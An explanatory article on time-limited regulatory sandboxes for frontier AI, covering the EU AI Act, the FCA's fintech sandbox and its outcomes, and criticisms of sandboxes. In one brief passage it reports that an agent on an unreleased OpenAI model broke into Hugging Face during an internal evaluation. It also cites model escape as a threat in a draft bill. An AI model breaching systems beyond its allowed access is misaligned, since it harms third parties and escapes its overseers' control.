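# Time-limited regulatory testing of frontier AI models, with powers to suspend

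## What a time-limited testing regime is

In a time-limited testing regime, a regulator lets a company try out a new product for a fixed period, under conditions they agree on beforehand, and keeps the power to order changes or end the trial. Financial regulators developed the arrangement in the 2010s under the name "regulatory sandbox", and the European Union adapted it for artificial intelligence in its AI Act of 2024. It is still mostly a proposal for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

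### The four marks

In a time-limited testing regime, a regulator supervises the test of a frontier AI model for a limited period, under a plan that the regulator and the company agree on before the test starts. If a serious risk appears, the regulator can stop the test or order the company to correct a fault.

The EU AI Act's *Chapter VI* defines an AI regulatory sandbox as a "controlled framework" in which a company can develop and test an innovative AI system "for a limited time under regulatory supervision". The company follows a testing plan (the Act calls it a "sandbox plan") that sets out objectives, conditions, timeframe, methodology and requirements. Article 57 lets the authority suspend a test, temporarily or permanently, when the company cannot bring a significant risk under control. In December 2026 the EU's member states recommended that regulatory sandboxes in general have procedures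 to suspend or end experiments that fail or could cause harm, as The Brussels Times reported in *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*.

A regulator supervises the test because, unlike an outside expert, it can also enforce the law. *Balancing Innovation and Oversight*, a survey of AI sandboxes by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, found that the supervisor is usually the body that already regulates the sector. The end date forces a decision on what happens next; test periods in the same survey run from three months to two years. The plan sets out in advance what the company may do, to avoid disputes after an accident. The power to correct or stop the test makes it defensible to start before anyone knows whether the product is safe.

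Many definitions add a fifth element, relief, meaning whatever the regulator gives up for the length of the test, such as a fine, a licence condition or the enforcement of a rule. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, says sandboxes usually offer such a waiver and notes that people also call it "mitigation". (In AI safety that word more often means a change to a model or its safeguards that reduces an identified risk, so "relief" is clearer.) But France's data protection authority, the CNIL, runs a sandbox that gives participants advice and no exemption, because EU data protection law allows none. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, defines a sandbox without mentioning relief, as a supervised space for testing products in real-world conditions before they reach the market. Relief seems better regarded as an incentive regulators offer to attract volunteers,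 so a regime that companies had to enter could do without it.

Suppose a developer has trained a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Before general release, the developer and the regulator agree on a 90-day test. Two hundred vetted security firms may use the model, the developer must log every session, and certain findings are grounds for a halt. In week five, the regulator learns from the logs that some users have found a way around a safeguard. It orders a repair and freezes new accounts until the repair works. If the repair fails, the regulator ends the test. On day 90, access closes and the regulator writes an exit report on what happened and what it learned.

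### The problem it addresses

Regulators need detailed knowledge to write detailed rules, and the companies developing a new technology have most of that knowledge. A regulator that writes rules before seeing the product in use is therefore partly guessing. Waiting until the product causes harm would show which rule was missing, but by then the product may be widely used and the harm done. Scholars of technology policy call this the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who described it in 1980.

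The right rule is harder to guess in advance for AI. As the Future of Privacy Forum points out, a model can pass its developer's internal tests and then perform worse in real use, and its outputs can vary even when the input stays the same. With frontier models, waiting for harm to show which rule is needed is also more dangerous. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has sent members of Congress a draft bill that names the dangers it considers grave enough to justify blocking a model: a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control, where the foreseeable result is more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. (The figures come from the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).)

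A supervised test is meant to produce the knowledge earlier and on a smaller scale. In its 2024 sandbox, the CNIL worked with France Travail, the French public employment agency, on a generative AI tool for jobseekers. It recommended standard prompts that steer users away from entering personal data, and filters that block sensitive terms. Utah's AI office spent the first half-year of its programme on mental health, and a state law on mental health chatbots followed. The Future of Privacy Forum reports both as successes, and regulators did learn something they could use. But these modest examples concern faults that turn up in ordinary use. The harms that worry people about frontier models are rare and severe, and a test lasting a few months could miss them.

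### Terms that are easy to confuse

"Frontier model" is a relative term, and each law or bill sets its own threshold. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The framework behind Anthropic's draft would instead apply to companies. According to Baker Botts, it would cover developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. This difference matters for testing before release, because a new system that nobody has yet paid for would seem to fall outside a law with a revenue test like the House bill's.

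A *model* is the trained network. A *system* is the product built on it, with its interface, its tools and its safeguards. The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The same Act regulates systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities, as the European Parliament's research service explains in EPRS's *AI Act* (2025). One model can sit inside a customer-service assistant and also inside an agent that runs commands on a company's servers. A test of the assistant will reveal little about the agent. (EU law calls the company that develops either of them a "provider"; "developer" is the more common word.)

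*Pre-deployment testing* is testing done before a model is released to customers or the public. It can include *real-world testing*, with actual users and settings, as long as the group is limited and general release comes later.

The word *sandbox* has two unrelated meanings. For engineers, it is an isolated computing environment, built to keep whatever runs inside from affecting anything outside. A regulatory sandbox is a legal programme whose participants may be serving real customers over the open internet. A regulator who hears that a developer tested a model "in a sandbox" should therefore ask which kind. Isolation can also fail, so a model can do damage while its developer is still testing it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The breach began during an internal evaluation and involved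 an unreleased OpenAI model, Broadband Breakfast reports.

*Suspension* is an order to stop, temporarily or permanently, and its effect depends on what is stopped. Under Article 57 of the AI Act, the authority can suspend a test. Under Anthropic's draft, a federal judge could halt a model's release or its use. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Department of Homeland Security could order a system already in operation to slow down or shut down. Halting a released model is more disruptive than halting a test, because customers' products that depend on the model stop working, whereas a halted test delays the developer by some weeks.

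### The bodies involved

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises the conduct of financial firms in the United Kingdom and opened the first programme called a regulatory sandbox. In the European Union, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models. Each member state also appoints national competent authorities to apply the AI Act at home. Some designate the organisations that assess products before sale, while others, called market surveillance authorities, police products already on sale.

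Two more bodies test frontier models without regulating them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the US Department of Commerce. The UK AI Security Institute is a research body inside the British government. Both rely on developers for access to models, and neither can order a developer to change or withhold a model.

### How it differs from its neighbours

A release licence, such as the authorisation a medicine needs before sale, gives a regulator the power to demand changes or withdraw the licence, but it has no test plan or test period. Some licences do expire, which ends a permission to sell rather than a test. A licence settles whether a product may go on the market, whereas a test produces evidence. EU law separates testing from market approval. According to the recitals of the Commission's sandbox rules of November 2026, reproduced in Europalov's *KI-forordningen*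 (2026), leaving a sandbox does not mean the system is approved for the market, although the bodies that later assess it should count the exit report in its favour.

In voluntary evaluations by CAISI or the UK institute, the developer usually gives evaluators access for a limited period before launch, with some agreement about what they will examine. No regulator is involved, and the evaluators cannot order the developer to correct or stop anything. If they find a dangerous flaw, they can tell the developer, who then decides what to do about it.

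A clinical trial has all four features. A drug regulator oversees it, a protocol written beforehand fixes the doses, the patients and the end point, and the regulator can halt it (in the United States, by a "clinical hold"). It is also compulsory in practice for anyone who wants to sell a new drug. Clinical trials are the best evidence that a compulsory regime of this kind can work in at least one field. It is uncertain how far the comparison applies to AI, because a developer may change a model's safeguards and tools from week to week, while a drug's formula stays the same during a trial.

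A company's internal safety test can have a plan and a deadline, and the company can stop it. But no regulator is involved, so the company can also lift the stop. Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security, and would extend the delay if progress by January did not satisfy it, as The National reported in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). The same day, the leaders of both Anthropic and OpenAI cited their own decisions to pause the testing and release of models when they called for stricter rules, according to Grande (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*. The length of each pause depends on the judgement of the company that bears its presumably high cost.

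An emergency ban lets a public authority order a stop without having supervised a test or agreed a plan, and the ban may or may not have an end date. The AI Kill Switch Act would create such a power, but only for incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave), so an accident during a test would not trigger it.

### No compulsory regime for frontier models

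The EU's AI regulatory sandbox also has all four marks, and it is the closest thing in force to a testing regime for advanced AI. It falls short in two ways. First, no developer has to enter a sandbox, although each member state must have one operating by 2 August 2027. Under the Commission's rules, companies apply to take part, and small firms get priority. Second, the sandbox is for AI systems, so a frontier model is included only as a component of a product. Since the amendment of July 2026, the AI Office may open its own EU-level sandbox, which is also for systems.

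The EU imposes compulsory duties on developers of general-purpose models. Since August 2025 they have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) sets out. Developers must also evaluate models that pose systemic risks, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw those models. The AI Act makes both the supervision and the power to stop a model compulsory, but it has no agreed test with an end date.

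In the United States, the federal measures are voluntary. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes the accord that six technology chief executives signed with President Trump in September 2026 as non-binding and reliant on internal and external auditors. Several bills would require evaluation before release or create a power to suspend dangerous systems, but none had become law by late November, according to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's overview of frontier AI requirements. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that the laws of California, New York and Illinois centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Connecticut has a narrower law, which Tam describes as focused on internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection. These state laws place standing duties on developers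 and do not set up supervised trials of particular models.

As of early December 2026, neither the European Union nor the United States has a mandatory regime in force for frontier developers that combines all four marks. This claim covers only those two jurisdictions. It could soon be out of date in the United States, where Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. The proposals before them include continuous independent evaluation of frontier models and a duty to keep a working "kill switch". AP found no consensus yet on which of these ideas might reach a final bill.

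## How financial regulators' sandboxes worked and what they achieved

In 2015, the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox*, a feasibility report to the British Treasury, proposed a "safe space" where businesses could try out new products without immediately facing every regulatory consequence. The FCA began taking applications for its sandbox in June 2016. More than fifty countries have since introduced sandboxes for finance, giving the field the longest record of using them.

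### A firm's way through the FCA sandbox

One early participant wanted to send money from Britain to South Africa by converting pounds into a digital currency and then into rand. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) describes the route it followed, which was the same for every participant.

The firm first had to show five things: that it carried out or supported financial business in the UK, that its idea was genuinely innovative, that consumers stood to gain, that it needed a sandbox to test the idea, and that it was ready to start. Readiness was the main hurdle, according to FinTech Weekly's *Is it still playtime in the sandbox?*, which reports that 24 of the 69 applications for the first intake met the criteria. Most entrants were start-ups, but large organisations could also take part. McKee and Troullinou (2022), in *The Evolution of the FCA Sandbox*, list Barclays,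 NatWest, the London Stock Exchange Group and the Post Office among the participants.

The FCA admitted firms in groups called cohorts and ran two six-month test periods a year. Each firm had its own case officer, who helped design the test and brought in specialists from elsewhere in the FCA. The FCA dropped the cohorts in 2021 and now accepts applications all year round.

UK law forbids regulated financial business without authorisation, and investors are reluctant to back a start-up that does not yet have it. The FCA usually dealt with this by granting a *restricted authorisation*. The firm met requirements proportionate to the small amount of business it would do during the test, and the authorisation limited it to the volumes in its testing plan. A firm that exceeded its limit would therefore break the terms of its licence as well as its agreement with the case officer.

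The FCA had three other tools. It could grant a *waiver*, which removed or changed one of its own rules for a single firm. It could give *individual guidance*, explaining how it interpreted a rule in a firm's case. It could also issue a *no-action letter*, promising not to take enforcement action over the test as long as the firm kept to the agreed terms. The letter binds only the regulator that signs it. The rule stays in force, and a customer who loses money can still bring a claim.

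The sandbox gave firms less relief than the phrase "safe space" suggests. Participants still had to meet the authorisation conditions for whatever they wanted to do. Several start-ups that hoped to underwrite insurance could not meet the initial requirements for an insurer, and their alternative was to act as intermediaries for an established insurer. Firms that wanted to run a trading venue had similar trouble because they needed substantial capital and stress-tested systems from the first day. Other firms had to change their tests because banks refused to open accounts for them, a problem the FCA could not fix.

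Beyond the volume limit, the FCA set standard safeguards for all tests and others tailored to each one. It often required firms that sent money by digital currency to guarantee the funds in transit and refund customers in full if the money went missing. One firm promised to sell a customer's house within 90 days or lend the customer 95% of the house's value, interest-free. The FCA made that firm hold extra capital to cover every loan it might have to make.

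In most tests of automated financial advice, a qualified adviser checked the algorithm's recommendations. One firm sent customers the automated report immediately but told them not to act on it until a second message confirmed that the advice was suitable. These checks protected customers, and each correction by an adviser recorded an error that the firm could use to improve the algorithm.

In the money-transfer test, every transfer arrived within an hour, the fastest in about two minutes, and at the best rates customers paid between 5% and 50% less than with the cheapest alternative. At the end of a test, the firm wrote a final report on its findings and next steps, whereas under the EU AI Act the regulator writes the exit report. The firm could then seek full authorisation, change the product or give up. Every firm also had to prepare an exit plan so that the test could end at any point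 with as little harm to customers as possible.

### Singapore and Australia

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued its sandbox guidelines in November 2016. The applicant proposes which requirements MAS should relax, and the two settle the terms case by case. The guidelines give examples of requirements that MAS may relax, such as minimum capital or a track record, and of requirements that it will keep, such as the confidentiality of customer information and the rules against money laundering.

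Singapore's guidelines also let MAS discontinue a test if it has not achieved its purpose, if the firm cannot comply with the full rules when the period ends, or if the firm breaches a condition. The firm can also choose to leave. MAS can also end a test over a flaw whose risks to customers or the financial system outweigh the product's benefits, but the wording also requires the firm to acknowledge that it cannot fix the flaw in the time available. If the firm disagrees, this ground seems not to apply, and MAS would have to rely on a breach of some other condition. A regulator that expects disputes would do better to leave out the acknowledgement requirement.

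Australia set fixed limits for all firms instead of negotiating a test plan with each one. In December 2016 the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) issued a *class exemption*, a general permission for every firm that meets its terms. After notifying ASIC, a firm could test certain products for up to 12 months without a licence and without ASIC approving the test. It could serve no more than 100 retail customers, with exposure of at most A$10,000 each for most products and A$5 million in total. It also needed arrangements to compensate customers and had to belong to a dispute-resolution scheme. Only a handful of firms used the exemption in its first years, and in 2020 the government replaced it with a broader one that lasts up to 24 months.

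The Australian design treats all firms alike and costs the regulator little. It works because the worst that can happen to most customers is that they lose money, and a rule can cap that loss in advance. However, the regulator has no case officer following the test, so it probably learns much less and finds out about problems late.

### What happened to the firms

According to the FCA's own report on the sandbox's first year, 75% of the firms in the first cohort completed their tests, which would be 18 of the 24. Around 90% of those that finished were moving toward a wider launch, and at least 40% received investment during or after the test. About a third changed their business model significantly because of what they learned. Most of the firms with a restricted authorisation later obtained a full one.

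These numbers are good, but the report has no comparison group to judge them against. The FCA had chosen firms that were innovative and ready to test, and some of them would have launched and found investors anyway. The FCA was also assessing a programme it had designed itself, and "continuing toward" a launch is a weaker result than launching. Over the first two cohorts, the FCA received 146 applications and accepted 50. Nine of the accepted firms never managed to test, some because they could not secure the partners they needed.

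Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues supplied the missing comparison in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024). They found that firms raised 15% more capital after entering the sandbox, and that their probability of raising any capital rose by 50%. The 50% is presumably relative, so a firm's 10% chance of raising money in some period would rise to 15%. Entry also had a significant positive effect on survival and patenting. The data run from 2014 to mid-2019, according to the researchers' VoxEU summary, *How regulatory sandboxes help fintechs raise funding*.

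The study used two comparisons. The first was between participants and firms that never entered the sandbox, so any difference could have arisen because the FCA picked better firms. The second was between firms already in the sandbox and firms that entered in later batches. Both groups passed the same selection, so a difference between them is less likely to reflect the quality of the firms. The two comparisons gave similar results. This is much better evidence than the FCA's percentages, but timing may still be a problem, because firms enter when they are ready to test, and firms at that stage are probably also about to seek funding.

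In an earlier version of the study, *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (2020), Cornelli and colleagues proposed two explanations, that investors knew more about a firm that a regulator had examined, and that the firm faced lower regulatory costs or less uncertainty about the rules. Hilary Allen, a law professor at American University and a persistent academic critic of sandboxes, points out that neither explanation requires the product to be any better. Her *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025) notes that the study does not rule out a third possibility, that investors responded to admission as a "stamp of approval".

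Other researchers have studied fintech (financial technology) more widely. Allen cites a 2020 study by Goo and Heo that also found a favourable effect on venture capital funding. *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) examines the whole industry. The industry-wide effect is more useful for policy, because participants' gains could come partly at the expense of rivals. If investors have a fixed amount to put into payment start-ups and move it toward the ones the FCA has admitted, every participant does better but the industry as a whole gains nothing.

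### What happened to their customers

All of these measures concern the firms. The FCA had four aims for its sandbox, and only the last, building consumer protection into new products, was directly about protecting the public. As evidence that it had met this aim, the FCA reported that all tests followed the standard safeguards, that staff worked with firms on special ones, and that one exit plan worked as intended. This evidence covers only precautions, and the FCA's report gives no figures for complaints, losses or refunds.

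In one sandbox test, a large firm and a fintech company tried out a savings product that used customers' transaction data to suggest when they could afford to set money aside. Customers who used it had a significantly higher savings rate during the test than a control group of similar customers. This shows that a sandbox test can measure a product's effect on customers. But the test covered a single product over a few months, and many financial harms take longer to appear. A borrower may default in the third year of a loan, and a policyholder may discover a gap in cover only when making a claim.

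Cornelli and colleagues, quoted by Allen, caution that their results do not necessarily mean that sandboxes are "unambiguously welfare-enhancing", because running one often takes public money and regulators have other objectives, such as consumer welfare and financial stability.

Canada has the most informative record of how sandboxes affected consumers. Its securities regulators relied heavily on them to supervise the online platforms where people trade and store cryptoassets. *Sandbox Fictions* (Sarro, 2025) examines the results. The regulators did reduce the greatest danger, that a platform's managers would steal or fail to safeguard their clients' assets. This mattered because the Canadian platform QuadrigaCX had collapsed in 2019 and the much larger FTX collapsed in 2022, both with clients' assets at stake.

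The Canadian regulators dealt less well with newer risks. Sarro found that they tended to act when a risk resembled one they already knew from ordinary securities trading, or after consumers had suffered harm serious enough to draw public attention. Close contact with the platforms did not reliably help them see unfamiliar risks early, although that is the benefit usually claimed for a sandbox.

The regulators also kept supervising platforms through firm-by-firm waivers long after the platforms had nominally left the sandbox, and 19 were operating that way when Sarro wrote. The terms sometimes differed between platforms without any public explanation. Waivers meant to last for a test had become the ordinary form of regulation, which a time limit is supposed to prevent. Sarro suggests that regulators decide in advance when general rules must replace individual waivers.

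### Ending a test early

The FCA's first-year report mentions one test that closed early, after the firm triggered its own exit plan because too few customers signed up. The plan worked, so a firm that wants to leave can do so in an orderly way. This is weaker evidence that an exit would be orderly if the regulator wanted to stop a test and the firm wanted to continue, and the report describes no test that the FCA itself ended. The FCA did restrict tests from the start, through volume limits, extra capital and human checks, which may have prevented some of the problems that would have justified a halt.

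Canadian regulators were slow to use their legal authority to keep the crypto platforms from operating. Sarro, quoted by Allen, observes that using it might have interfered with their efforts to appear friendly to innovation. During 2023 and 2024 they also tolerated trading in stablecoins (cryptoassets whose issuers try to hold their value steady, usually against a currency), despite having said publicly that this broke the terms of the waivers. A power to halt a test is less useful if using it could hurt the regulator's reputation. Singapore's written grounds for discontinuation help a little, since a regulator that has published its reasons in advance will find it harder to explain why it did nothing.

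### Criticisms and replies

Selecting firms raises problems of fairness as well as statistics. Knight and Mitchell, in *The Sandbox Paradox*, warn that a sandbox may be unfair to competitors outside it, who must follow the ordinary rules while a chosen rival does not. Allen adds that selection distorts what the regulator learns. Because entry is voluntary, the sandbox teaches the regulator nothing about firms that didn't need it because they designed their products to comply with existing law, or about firms that claim the law does not apply to them, which may be the ones it most needs to understand. Allen also says that regulators often have few established criteria for choosing among applicants. That seems less true of the FCA, which published five, although "genuinely innovative" leaves much to judgement. A class exemption like Australia's removes the unfairness but gives up the close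 supervision from which a regulator might learn. No design with voluntary entry seems able to avoid both unfairness and gaps in what the regulator learns.

Another criticism is that sandboxes can bias the regulator towards the firms it supervises. The FCA assigns a case officer to each firm, helps the firm design its test and then counts its launch as a success. Allen argues that this makes the regulator a "cheerleader" (a word she takes from the legal scholar Deirdre Ahern), and that it may also adopt the firm's point of view because most of its information comes from the firm. It may even hesitate to share what it learns with other regulators that are supporting their own firms. The FCA could reply that close contact helps its case officers understand a business well enough to add the right safeguards, and the extra capital behind the house-sale guarantee is a fair example. Close contact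 can have both effects. Sarro proposes that sandboxes aim to test new ways of protecting consumers rather than to promote innovation for its own sake. This seems right, since staff whose success is measured by launches have a reason to want every test to end in one.

A firm can also use its admission to a sandbox as advertising. The political economists Eric Brown and Dóra Piroska have called this "riskwashing", because the regulator's involvement makes a risky product look safe. Deloitte (2018), reporting on firms' experience of the FCA sandbox, listed increased credibility in the market among the top reasons for applying. The FCA itself said that one benefit of the sandbox was that its oversight reassures investors. Supporters and critics agree that the regulator's involvement is reassuring, but disagree about whether the reassurance is deserved.

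The FCA reviewed the firms' technology and resistance to cyberattack before the tests, so investors had some reason to give participants credit for passing. But a small test with refunds and human checks does not show that a product will be safe at full scale without them. Professional investors presumably understand this, though ordinary customers may not, and the funding studies provide no evidence of what customers believed.

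Competition between countries could make regulators more lenient. Ross Buckley and colleagues, whom Allen cites, describe a "signaling effect" in which a country opens a sandbox to show the world that it is open for business. Allen objects that this also tells innovators that the country will put their products ahead of full enforcement of the law. She adds that the signal weakens as more countries send it, so each has less to gain. This argument is plausible, but it rests mainly on incentives. The closest thing to direct evidence for it is the Canadian regulators' concern to appear innovation-friendly. The British record is evidence against it, since would-be insurers could not get past the ordinary requirements. Demand in Britain has not faded either, as the FCA (2026) announced in the spring that applications to its sandbox and a related service had risen by 49% in a year.

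Cooperation between regulators might reduce the pressure to compete, but the main attempt produced very little. The Global Financial Innovation Network, a group of financial regulators, invited firms in 2020 to test products in several countries at once. Each applicant had to meet the entry criteria of every country where it wanted to operate. Allen reports that 38 firms applied, nine passed the assessment, two reached live testing, and no second cohort followed.

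The criticism of sandboxes with the strongest numerical evidence is that they are expensive, because they need skilled staff to give each firm individual attention. Buckley, Dirk Zetzsche and their co-authors told regulators in 2020 that they could not seriously promote innovation without making such staff available. In a 2019 study by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance and the office of the UN Secretary-General's advocate for inclusive finance, almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed said they had significantly underestimated the resources a sandbox would take. The same study found that regulators could settle most of the questions raised by sandbox tests without live testing, often through a cheaper "innovation office" that answers firms' queries.

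Allen concludes that guidance may provide most of the benefit and that relaxing rules may be unnecessary. She is probably correct about legal questions. A start-up that wants to know whether its app counts as a payment service needs only an answer from a lawyer at the regulator. But no lawyer could have told the money-transfer firm how long its transfers would take, or the savings firm whether its customers would save more. Because live tests are expensive, a regulator should keep them for questions it can answer only by observing real use and deal with the rest by letter.

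### How the FCA now tests AI

The FCA runs two programmes for AI, for different stages of development. Its *Supercharged Sandbox* is for firms that are still experimenting. Participants work in a secure cloud environment with powerful processors, so the programme is partly a sandbox in the engineers' sense. NayaOne, which supplies the platform, reports in *Inside the FCA's Supercharged Sandbox Showcase* (2026) that the FCA selected 23 firms from 132 applications for the first cohort. They worked for about five months, and 20 of them presented their systems at an event in London in January 2026.

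The FCA's AI Live Testing scheme takes firms that have a working prototype and expect to launch soon (FCA, *AI Live Testing now open for applications*, 2026). They test the system in real market conditions, with support from the FCA and Advai, a London company that specialises in testing AI. The FCA first consulted on the idea and received 67 responses from financial firms, technology companies, academics and civil society (FCA, *AI Live Testing*, 2025).

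The first group of seven, including NatWest, Monzo and Santander, joined in October 2025. A second group of eight, including Barclays, Experian and UBS, began testing in April 2026. Scottish Widows, part of Lloyds Banking Group, is in both groups. The second group's projects include support for people making investments, explanations of credit scores, the detection of money laundering, and "agentic payments", in which an AI agent pays on a customer's behalf. The scheme tests firms that use AI applications built for finance, not the companies that train frontier models. The FCA also puts much less emphasis on relief than it did in 2016. It has said that it will rely on its existing frameworks and avoid additional regulations for AI, and it mainly offers participants technical and regulatory support.

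The second group is due to finish by the end of 2026, and the FCA plans to publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027. Until then, only qualitative results are available. In October 2026 the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice. It contains 20 short case studies, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). The material comes from both AI programmes, ordinary supervision and discussions with industry, so it is difficult to credit any particular lesson to a test.

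Many of the faults concern management more than technology. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) reports that some firms had put AI tools into use before deciding who was responsible for them, and that staff had no clear way to raise or challenge risks when they emerged. Others assumed, without checking, that customers would understand what an AI system told them. One firm, however, had used AI to reword its replies to complaints and tested the new wording on a sample of consumers, who found it clearer, before introducing it.

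These findings are sensible, but they come from a small number of firms. AI Live Testing has so far taken 14 companies. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that a joint survey by the FCA and the Bank of England found that 86% of firms now use AI. The FCA already regards a single test as insufficient for AI agents, which act on their own. It now says that agents need continuous assurance, and that firms should report significant AI failures and near-misses after the systems are in use.

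## Who can enter a test, and what they gain

British financial firms had a strong reason to join the FCA's sandbox, because the law barred them from doing business without authorisation and the sandbox offered a manageable way to get it. An AI developer in the European Union, however, can usually launch a product without permission. Marcelin notes in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a research note for the European Parliament, that entry to the EU's sandboxes is voluntary. An EU sandbox therefore has to offer developers something they want, and its rules have to allow their products in.

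### Which products the EU admits

Under *Article 57* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, a sandbox admits innovative AI systems for a limited time before their developers place them on the market or put them into service. Products already on sale therefore cannot enter. This is a problem for frontier developers, which often put a new model into an existing assistant and keep the assistant's name. Article 57 does not settle whether the updated assistant is a new system. If it is not, the best-known AI products could no longer enter a sandbox, so an authority that wanted to admit them would have to treat a major change of model as a new product.

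The authority also has to decide what counts as innovative. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, observes that regulators don't usually have the skills to do this. Spain, which ran the first sandbox under the Act, gave innovation or technical complexity 20% of the marks when choosing participants. Ahern also thinks sandboxes should take products nearly ready for sale and leave early experiments to laboratories. A frontier developer a few weeks from launch would easily meet that condition.

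The larger obstacle is that only "systems" qualify, which excludes a newly trained model with no product around it, however capable it is. A developer could put a simple chat window on the model and apply with the resulting system. But the chat product would then be supervised under the rules for systems, while the duty to assess the model's most serious risks belongs to a separate chapter of the Act, which the Commission enforces. A successful test might therefore not examine whether the model can help someone build a weapon.

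### Which frontier products qualify for the AI Office's sandbox

The European Union's July 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, added Article 57(3a), which lets the AI Office open its own sandbox for the systems listed in Article 75(1). It also rewrote that list, which now contains two groups.

One group is AI systems built on a general-purpose model, where the same company or corporate group developed both. The other is AI systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine. The Commission decides which services are "very large", a formal status under the EU's Digital Services Act. As exceptions to the first group, national authorities keep systems related to products under EU safety law, such as machinery and medical devices, and systems that serve as safety components in critical infrastructure. They also keep certain systems provided by police forces,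 border agencies and financial institutions, and systems for the administration of justice.

Applied to familiar kinds of product, the list gives these results:

| Product | Supervisor | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, which OpenAI runs on its own models | AI Office | One company developed the model and the system |
| Google's Gemini assistant | AI Office | One corporate group developed both |
| AI answers inside Google Search | AI Office | Google Search is a very large search engine |
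| A start-up's legal research tool built on Anthropic's Claude | National authority | Different companies developed the model and the system |
| A frontier developer's own software for a medical device | National authority | Exception for products under EU safety law |
| A frontier developer's own safety system for a power grid | National authority | Exception for critical infrastructure |

The AI Office therefore supervises most of the products that frontier developers sell under their own names, but not most of the products that other companies build on the same models. For example, a national authority supervises Microsoft's assistant when it runs on an OpenAI model, assuming that Microsoft's stake in OpenAI does not make the two companies one undertaking. If Microsoft puts the same assistant into Bing, which is a very large search engine, the AI Office becomes the supervisor.

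The AI Office may open its sandbox but does not have to, and the regulation sets no deadline. Member states can still run sandboxes for systems under their own supervision, and according to the recitals, the EU-level sandbox should not overlap with the national ones. OpenAI could therefore probably take a new version of ChatGPT only to the AI Office, and would have no sandbox to apply to until the AI Office opens one.

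Small firms and start-ups have priority in the AI Office's sandbox, and so do "small mid-caps", companies that have recently outgrown the definition of a small or medium-sized firm. This priority makes sense for national sandboxes, where many applicants are small, but it suits the AI Office's sandbox poorly because few small firms train their own general-purpose models and build products on them. It would mainly help those few and the small suppliers whose systems run inside very large platforms. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would wait behind these firms, although the regulator would probably learn more about frontier risks from testing one of the larger companies' products.

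### How many sandboxes are open

The original Act gave member states until 2 August 2026 to have a sandbox running, and the amendment moved the date to 2 August 2027. When negotiators agreed on the extension in May 2026, only one of the 27 countries had an operating sandbox, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026). Others may have opened since. A country can also meet its obligation by joining another country's sandbox.

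The slow start was foreseeable. Ahern went through each country's public plans in June 2025 and found Spain's sandbox running, five countries working on theirs and four that had declared an intention to set one up. She found no detailed plans for sixteen countries, including France, Germany, Ireland and Italy. Her categories add up to 26 countries and omit Greece. Most of the countries furthest ahead had already run a financial sandbox, and that experience seemed to help some of them. But eight of the sixteen countries without detailed plans had run one too, so experience was not enough.

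Spain received 44 applications for its first round and accepted 12, all for high-risk systems, the category of system with the heaviest duties under the Act. They included a credit-scoring tool, a system that transcribes emergency calls, a face-recognition system, a program that checks job applications against the requirements of a post, and an early-warning system for incidents in crowds. Testing began in April 2025. Marcelin reports that in December 2025 the Spanish supervisory agency used the experience to publish guidelines on complying with the Act. The guidelines were useful and reached firms that had never been in the sandbox. However, none of the projects Ahern describes is a general-purpose assistant, so Spain's experience offers little evidence about testing frontier products.

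### What a participant gets

A participant first gets guidance from the authority, which explains what it expects and how to meet the Act's requirements. The authority also helps the developer identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and judge whether its mitigations work. A start-up might otherwise have to pay a law firm for some of this advice, and the firm could not tell it what the regulator will accept.

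A participant is also protected from fines for breaking the AI Act if it keeps to its testing plan and the terms of participation, and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. If a regulator responsible for another law took an active part in the supervision and gave guidance on compliance, the protection extends to administrative fines under that law.

For a large developer, this extension may be the most valuable part of the offer. General-purpose assistants usually fall outside the high-risk category, so few of the Act's duties for systems apply to them and the developer has little to be fined for. But these assistants process a great deal of personal data, and fines under EU data protection law can reach 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, or $800 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion. The wider protection should often be available, because a sandbox that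 processes personal data has to involve the competent data protection authority.

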